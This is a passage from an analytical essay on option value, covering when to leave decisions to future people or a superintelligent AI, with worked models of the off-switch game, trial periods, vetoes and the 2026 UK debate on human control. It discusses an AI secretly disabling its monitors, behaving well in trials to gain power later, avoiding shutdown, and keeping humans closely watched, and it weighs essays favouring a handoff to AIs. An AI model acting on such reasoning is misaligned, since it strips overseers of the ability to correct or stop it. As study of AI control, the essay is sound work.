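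Yudkowsky gives the best argument for trusting humanity as a starting point. People who think humanity is rotten must be comparing it with something better, and their idea of something better came from a human mind. A good process of reflection could build on the part of us that recoils from bad outcomes.

Yudkowsky also gives a strong argument that a humanity that has reflected might choose badly. Perhaps only 20% of people care about kindness, or would after reflection. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might agree that anyone with enough computing power may do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. He considered this a real possibility but refused to rule it out in the design, because programmers who fixed the result in advance would be taking over the world.

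### Good reasons and other influences

*For A Deep Reflection* argues that we should expect people to decide better after careful thought. Anyone who denies this should want less thought than we now give to big decisions, since we are unlikely to be giving them exactly the right amount. This is a good reply to people who distrust reflection in general, but it addresses only how much people reflect. How well they decide also depends on what influences them while they reflect.

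Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether to include it in their reflection. Afterwards they would say the book had opened their eyes, but their present self might call it brainwashing. One test for brainwashing is whether the same method could have persuaded them of any conclusion. A speaker who could convince us of anything gives us no reason to believe what we end up believing. However, most people who love their hometown would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few of us call that brainwashing. The test would also miss any harmful ideas that spread because of their particular content.

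The order in which people meet ideas may matter too. Someone who reads the novel at the start of their reflection could interpret everything else differently from someone who reads it at the end. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill worried that AI advisers might influence people more subtly, by reinforcing their existing ethical views.

Values can also become dominant without anyone being persuaded to adopt them. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, and may have more children to help later generations, so people with their values could gradually come to control most resources. Forethought sees some hope for altruism in this. But the same process favors anyone who saves patiently, including someone who wants to build shrines to themselves.

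A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argues that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody tests them against experience. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 50 steps is sound only about 61% of the time. The commenter therefore favors expanding into space while reflecting. That seems the wrong remedy because people can't undo expansion, but small, reversible experiments in how to live could provide some of the same evidence.

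*The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic, arguing that humanity lacks a workable moral framework, is bad at philosophy, and doesn't realize how bad it is. On this view, people would need to correct these flaws before they could reflect well, and they might not succeed.

### Whether people would end up in the same place

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their moral disputes are really disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. More knowledge should settle some of these disputes.

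Forethought gives several reasons why the present agreement may not last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people with different goals can all want them. With enough technology, people could pursue their ultimate goals directly. Someone who values only pleasure might then aim for undifferentiated bliss, and someone who values satisfied preferences might find that life almost worthless. People also conform because it benefits them. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

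People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot and have gone only 10 metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart at that point, but nearly 3 kilometres apart after 100 miles.

How much people would disagree after reflecting depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are, people have something to converge on. If what is good for each person instead depends on where their own reflection would lead, Forethought sees little reason to expect them to agree in enough detail. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of mind produce it most efficiently.

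### Knowing better and doing better

If there are moral facts, people are more likely to agree about what is best but less likely to act on it. The truth might seem strange to most people or demand a great deal of them. They might accept it and carry on as before, as many people do with the belief that they should give more to charity. If accepting it would force them to act, they might prefer not to find out. If there are no moral facts, people's conclusions will be closer to what they already want, so they will probably act on them, but those conclusions will differ from person to person.

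Multiplying the overall chance that people converge by the overall chance that they act on the result can overstate the chance of both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moral facts are as likely to exist as not. If they exist, people have a 90% chance of converging and a 30% chance of acting on the result. If they don't, these chances are 10% and 90%. The overall chances are then 50% for convergence and 60% for action, which multiply to 30%. The actual chance of both is only 18%, because people are less likely to act in the case where they are more likely to converge.

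The best argument that people would act on their conclusions is that they will be rich. Most people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their altruistic ones, so once somebody has everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could lead them to spend the rest of their money on it. Forethought thinks this will increase the share of resources that people spend altruistically, but doubts that they will spend most of their resources that way. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Selfish wants can also be unlimited. Somebody might want as many happy copies of themselves as possible, or more galaxies than a rival.

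People may also not want to do what their wiser selves would choose. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would no longer give their partner's interests special importance, but few people would cancel the present for that reason.

### Ideal reflection and what people actually do

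Ideal reflection defines one standard for judging a later choice, and the reflection people actually do can fail to meet it. A society may debate for centuries and still decide badly because powerful groups chose the speakers or because everyone was tired of debating.

A society can reflect and still choose badly often enough to make the option's value negative. Take the original project, worth +10 in the good state and −30 in the bad one, where "good" and "bad" now refer to our reflected preferences. If a society that has reflected approves the project 95% of the time in the good state and 20% in the bad one, leaving the option open is worth 4.75 − 3 = +1.75. If the society's debate favours whatever powerful people want, and it approves the project 50% of the time in the bad state, the option is worth 4.75 − 7.5 = −2.75.

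The ideal of reflection also has problems. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. It can't explain the patterns to him, and they are probably not conscious. It tells him it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. He has no obvious way to tell whether it has understood something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about. He could ask which kind of reflection he would choose after ideal reflection, but that is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system.

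Carlsmith's most useful reply is that a vague standard can still rule things out. His possible idealized selves may disagree about the best world, but none of the plausible ones wants to spend everything on torturing cats. This fits Yudkowsky's rule about cheesecake. The present chooser has good reason to close an option now if nearly every reasonable way of reflecting would lead people to condemn it, and much less reason if different ways would lead to different verdicts.

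Someone in the present could also inspect the result before it takes effect. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the future the AI had worked out and could switch the process off but not change it. But even a good future would probably shock the judge. He suggests that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led to such marriages. A judge who rejected everything shocking would protect the present's prejudices as well as its values.

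### Compromise without agreement

Groups that never agree on values can still trade. Forethought considers this the most likely route to a very good future, though it requires the right conditions. Suppose most people would be happy with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes the same resources can also serve both groups' goals. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might agree to create beings who have both.

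Trade helps much less when both groups want unlimited amounts of incompatible things. Two people who each want everyone to worship a different god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Forethought also expects more people to have unlimited wants once they are very rich, which would leave fewer easy bargains.

For option value, the harm that trade can prevent may matter more than the good it creates. Suppose a minority controls 10 of 100 units of resources, and each unit it spends is worth 1 by its own standard. The others plan to use digital minds in a way that makes those minds suffer. The minority counts this as a loss of 30, but the plan is worth only 2 units to the others. If nobody could use the resources, the result would be worth 0.

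| What happens | Value by the minority's standard |
|---|---|
| The others go ahead | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| The minority pays them 2 units not to | 8 |
| It pays, and the others have no use for more than 40 units and hand over the rest | 8 + 52 = 60 |
| It pays, but somebody carries out a threat that does equal harm | 8 − 30 = −22 |

In the second row, an option that was worth −20 becomes positive although nobody has changed their mind. The minority needs only enough resources to pay and a legal system that enforces the deal.

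The last row describes the main danger. Someone with no use for suffering minds could threaten to create them unless the minority meets their demands, and a group known to care about suffering is an obvious target. If the probability that someone carries out such a threat is t, the option is worth 8 − 30t, which is negative when t is above about 27%. Forethought warns that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad things matter more than good ones. It has not studied threats closely, and is unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

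MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now says 5% to 10%, partly because of these arguments about trade. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a model in a companion essay multiplies only factors between zero and one, so it leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. This is a serious omission for assessing option value, because a model with no negative outcomes can never show that an option is worth closing. The discussion of threats partly makes up for this omission.

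Compromise also requires many people to have some power. A surprising number of early readers told Forethought that even a global dictator, under good conditions, would probably work out what was best and do it. The dictator would have to start from acceptable values, reason well and act on the conclusion. When power is widely shared, a minority who do this can bargain with everyone else, but under a dictator that minority would have nothing to bargain with.

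## Leaving the choice to a superintelligent AI

A superintelligent AI, meaning one far better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking, could have as much power as a global dictator. But it would differ from a human dictator in ways that affect the value of leaving it a choice. It might know far more than the people who handed it the decision. Its values could be unrelated to theirs, since they would come from training rather than a human upbringing. It could find courses of action that nobody had thought of, so nobody would have decided whether to leave them open. If it chose badly, people might have no way to take the decision back.

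### Options that nobody left open

In the earlier examples, the present chooser knew what options the future chooser would have. The retiring director could cap her successor's spending because she knew what he might do with the money. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption. They use "reach" to mean the range of actions and situations open to an agent because of its abilities. An AI with great reach might be able to manipulate people in ways no human can, or become involved in high-stakes automated negotiations that would never have taken place if people had kept the decision.

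Delegating is better if the agent's choices on the problems it would face after taking over are worth more on average, by the present chooser's standard, than the present chooser's own choices on the problems they would face if they decided for themselves.

In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and the same goals. Alice will come across one of three boxes. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and one has a negative average, so she would leave it shut. Bob might come across any of these or either of two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If each person's possible boxes are equally likely, Alice can expect about 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so Alice should let Bob act for her even if he charges a fee of 1. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score that also counts missed gains as losses. Expected payoff is a better measure here,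 because under their score Alice loses points for refusing a bad bet that might have won.

Whether to leave a choice to an AI depends on the options it would have as well as on its values. Even an AI with values opposed to ours would do more good than the present chooser could if its worst option were better than the present chooser's best. Putting an AI with exactly our values in charge would still be a mistake if doing so provoked a confrontation that would end badly even with the best decisions.

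Suppose that deciding for ourselves is worth 2. A superintelligent AI would gain 10 for us if its values were good enough, but there is a probability r that they are not, in which case we would lose 100. Handing over the decision is worth

10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r,

which is more than 2 only if r is below about 7.3%. The break-even point depends on how the AI's reach affects gains and losses.

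| What the AI can do | Gain if its values are good | Loss if they are bad | Highest acceptable r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| Serious harm | 10 | 100 | 7.3% |
| Much more harm, no more good | 10 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Much more of both | 100 | 1,000 | 8.9% |

The last row matters for people who think the enormous benefits of superintelligence would justify a large risk. If greater reach multiplies gains and losses equally, the acceptable risk hardly changes. It stays below 1 in 11 (about 9.1%) however large both become, because a loss is still ten times as large as a gain. Nobody can yet measure r reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

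### One kind of decision or all of them

The first row of the table could describe an AI that schedules operations in a hospital. Its values might be as doubtful as those of a more powerful AI, but it can do only limited harm before somebody notices and overrules it. So people can reasonably delegate such a decision to an AI they would never trust with everything.

Delegating every decision to an AI is worse than the sum of many small delegations, because the AI can use its power over one decision to affect another. An AI that runs a hospital and also chooses its inspectors can hide its mistakes. This makes the strict theorem about delegating every possible decision more relevant to an AI than to human successors, who might never face an option that only a bad chooser would use. Such options are easy to imagine for an AI. One is the ability to disable its monitors secretly, which an AI with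 bad values might use at the first opportunity and one with good values would have little use for.

Delegating small decisions also lets people learn about the agent. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a "bandit" problem, in which someone tries different choices and gradually learns which works best. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An irreversible handover is the extreme case, since people get only one trial.

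A good record on small decisions may also be weak evidence about large ones. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that an AI's values are bad, and that an AI with good values would certainly pass a trial period. If an AI with bad values had only a 10% chance of passing, a pass would reduce r to about 2.4%, well under the limit of 7.3%. But an AI with bad values that wanted more power later would have a reason to behave well now. If it had a 90% chance of passing, a pass would reduce r only to about 18%.

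### When an AI decides whether to leave us an option

An AI may have to decide whether to leave humans the option of stopping it. The AI is then the present chooser, and humans are the later choosers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision with a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human lets it go ahead with probability π(U) and otherwise switches it off. Compared with the better of the robot's other two choices, waiting is worth

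E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The first term is then E[max(U, 0)], which can't be less than either E[U] or 0. The same argument shows that free information never lowers a decision's expected value. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly prefers to leave the switch working, even when it is very confident that the action is good.

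Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −30. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 6. Waiting for a rational human to decide has an expected value of 9, so the human's option to stop the robot is worth 3. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the expected value of waiting is 9 − 12e. The option then has negative value when e is above 25%.

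The more certain the robot is about what to do, the fewer mistakes a human can make before the off switch has negative value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler wouldn't know when to press an off switch, so they say it would be irresponsible to provide one. If the car is 99% sure that continuing is worth +10 and gives a 1% chance that it is worth −30, the switch has negative value once the passenger's error rate exceeds about 3%. A completely certain robot would leave the switch working only for someone who never made a mistake.

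When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting becomes

σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the covariance between U and whether the robot is allowed to act. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it just as often but at random. So the off-switch formula is the earlier formula for an option that somebody else will use, with the roles of the human and the AI swapped.

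Designers could give the robot more reason to wait by making it less certain about what humans want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with exaggerated doubts is worse at choosing what to propose. The problem grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is discouraging for an AI that can do a great many things.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes. The original analysis of unreliable humans had assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people mostly err when little is at stake. In the extended model, a human who errs with probability e is equivalent to a rational human who, with probability e, wants the opposite of what is good for them. The robot therefore has to treat an unreliable human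 as someone who sometimes shares its goal and sometimes opposes it.

In this version, people can also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. In the 90% example, if people stop every bad action but also block 40% of good ones, waiting is worth 0.6 less than going ahead. If they never block a good action but miss half the bad ones, waiting is worth 1.5 more. An overcautious supervisor can therefore give a well-meaning robot more reason to avoid supervision than a careless one does.

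Neither version gives much assurance about a superintelligent AI. In the original theorem, the rational human knows whether the action is good, but real people may be unable to judge a plan that depends on science they don't understand. A very capable AI could come to trust even careful adults' judgment as little as the car trusts the toddler's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that, in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

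The theorem also assumes that the robot's goal is the human's good. An AI with some other goal generally has a reason to avoid being stopped, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. An AI with the right goal may still be wrong about its own reliability. By our standard, an off switch can be well worth keeping even when the AI sincerely calculates that the switch has negative value.

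### What the AI might want

An AI that pursued the preferences we would have after reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition, would be the safest to leave a choice to. Its actions might shock us, but its greater knowledge and power would help it satisfy those preferences. While it was unsure what they were, it would also have a reason to keep our options open.

An indifferent AI wouldn't wish to harm us, but it would have goals we don't share and might want the same land, energy and raw materials as we do. Its reach would be greater than ours, so it could cause far more suffering than factory farming has.

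An AI might do a great deal of good even if its values differ from ours. In 2018, Paul Christiano asked which AIs would be good successors even if they were unaligned, meaning that nobody had managed to get them to try to do what people want. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor is worth at least 0.9. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that an average unaligned AI might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it. If such an AI is therefore worth 0.25, handing it control is better than trying for an aligned AI only if trying carries more than a 75% risk of extinction.

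Christiano distinguished whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it would do good with its power. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible ruler. People who compare AIs to children tend to expect them to grow into interesting adults, but he thought it just as reasonable to compare them to corporations, which can spread across the world while pursuing little except profit. He also worried that companies would design AIs to seem sympathetic, making it harder to tell which ones deserved sympathy.

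Even so, he strongly preferred an aligned AI to an unaligned one that would probably be good, because an aligned AI would leave people free to think longer before doing anything irreversible. This is an option-value argument, so its strength depends on what people would do with that time.

Others have since given more reasons to take unaligned successors seriously. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people dismiss such futures partly because they picture a paperclip maximizer. The Twitter poll it cites is weak evidence for this, but a paperclip maximizer is a poor guide to the range of possible AIs. An AI with strange goals might be conscious and enjoy achieving them, which would give its future some value on many moral views. But it might also create conscious workers that suffered, which could make the future much worse. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and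 value alignment*, say it is far from obvious that AIs should follow human preferences, and they point out that some humans are sadists.

The most direct recent argument for handing over power is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). Bentham's Bulldog writes that AIs could become more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to make them during very rapid technological change. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and ours is probably making some too. For instance, humans might mistreat enormous numbers of digital minds and ignore any AI that told them to stop.

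According to the essay, before most important decisions pass to AIs, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are good at philosophy and have stable but revisable values. The AIs should also have made good decisions when the stakes were low. The essay's author guesses that a world under human control would be worth less than 1% of the best possible one if there are moral facts, and that a successful handoff would probably come close to the best.

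With these guesses, the case for a handoff looks overwhelming if failure has zero value, since the handoff then needs only a 1% chance of success. If failure would be a tenth as bad as success would be good, it needs a chance of about 10%. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, it needs just over 50%. So the comparison depends at least as much on how bad an AI's mistakes could be as on how much people would waste.

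Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry about irreversibility by noting that humans can lock in harmful institutions too. He adds that if people hand power to AI early, they should ideally be able to undo it through a legal process, such as calling a constitutional convention. Such a process makes sense for a limited handoff. But once a superintelligent AI made most decisions, it could probably block the process, so people could take power back only if the AI let them. An AI with good values might agree, but people would have little reason to ask it, and an AI with bad values would refuse.

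### Whose options an intelligent AI would preserve

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would keep options open whatever its goals were. It couldn't predict what it would need in the distant future, so it would avoid irreversible actions. Humans produce new ideas and ways of living that might turn out to be useful, so it would avoid destroying or controlling us.

The ordinary theorem about menus implies that an AI has a reason to preserve its own options, but these may not be our options. A timber company that delays felling a forest until prices rise keeps its own choice open, and the people who live in the forest may have no say in when the delay ends. An AI could likewise leave a planet untouched for a million years because it hadn't yet decided what to build there.

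When a superintelligent AI leaves options to humans, the humans choose how to use them. Suppose human creativity is worth 3 to the AI, but there is a 5% chance that free humans will build a rival or switch it off, which would be a loss of 100. Leaving humans free is then worth 3 − 5 = −2 to the AI. It might get most of the benefit of human creativity by keeping a small, closely watched population. Uncertainty about its future needs would not change this unless it also made human freedom more useful or less dangerous to the AI.

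The hope is better justified for an AI whose goal is to do what we would want, but which is uncertain what that is. To achieve its goal, it has to avoid destroying things we might turn out to value, and our choices are evidence about what those are. Its caution helps us because it has this goal, which general intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

### What a veto preserves

People could let an AI make proposals and keep the right to reject them. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The comparison is fair if people and the AI differ only in skill. But Carlsen wants to win, and everyone can see who won, while an AI may have different goals from people and its results may be harder to judge. A beginner who suspected that Carlsen had bet on his opponent might be right to keep the veto, and so might people who suspect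 that an AI doesn't share their goals.

In the earlier example, deciding for ourselves is worth 2, and leaving the choice to the AI either gains 10 or loses 100. Suppose people can veto the AI's plan and decide for themselves, but they wrongly reject 30% of good plans.

| Share of bad plans that people reject | Highest acceptable r |
|---|---|
| No veto | 7.3% |
| 0% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 35% |

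A veto that often blocks good plans can still be well worth having if it reliably blocks the disastrous ones too. If it blocks none of those, the veto makes the AI less useful and no safer.

An AI with bad values would try to propose plans that people would accept. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park 2026), a study of AI advice in organizations, explains that a system which chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers sign every decision. In Park's experiments, the training companies use to align their models made an openly available model much less able to change its recommendation, even when the situation gave it good reason to. Someone who can only accept or reject the AI's recommendation may never see the plan they would have preferred. A veto preserves more of people's choice if they can also get proposals from advisers who don't share the AI's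 training.

### The 2026 debate about human control

These questions entered ordinary politics in 2026. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Josh Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He also quoted the AI Security Institute's letter, which says that companies are already using AI to build their next models and that nobody knows whether AI could eventually do this without people (transcript in Liam Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

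Part of the concern is speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In November 2026 he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

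Waiting in this way keeps open the option of not handing over, but it is valuable only if people learn something and can act on it. Suppose r is 15%, so handing over now is worth −6.5 and deciding for ourselves is worth 2. If tests during the wait would catch 80% of AIs with bad values and never reject a good one, waiting for the results is worth about 5.7. If the tests reveal nothing, people who are free to refuse still get 2, which is no more than they would have got without waiting.

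Whoever reads the results may be unable or unwilling to refuse. A company afraid of losing to a competitor might go ahead regardless, and the rest of humanity would then get −6.5 after a delay. The delay would have preserved the company's option but no one else's. Amodei's plan would also let governments block risky training, making them later choosers too. This would help if a government used the power for the public, but it might make things worse if the government wanted the AI for itself, since it could block everyone else.

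"Humans" in Burnham's principle is similarly broad. A veto would count as human control whether one president, one company or a group of elected governments held it, but these choosers would use it very differently. Future digital minds, if they can suffer, would have a stake in the decision but no share in the veto. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens elsewhere. Like a cap on a successor's spending, this limit helps only while the AIs obey it.

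Requiring humans always to keep control would also close an option, because people could not let an AI choose even if they one day had excellent evidence that it would choose better than they could by their own reflected preferences. Someone who expects later people to judge that evidence badly has a reason to want a permanent rule, but it would bind our descendants in the way Paine objected to. Later governments could still repeal the rule, whereas they might be unable to undo a handover. While r is so hard to estimate, that difference is a good reason to keep control in human hands now and let people who know more about the AIs decide whether to keep it there permanently.
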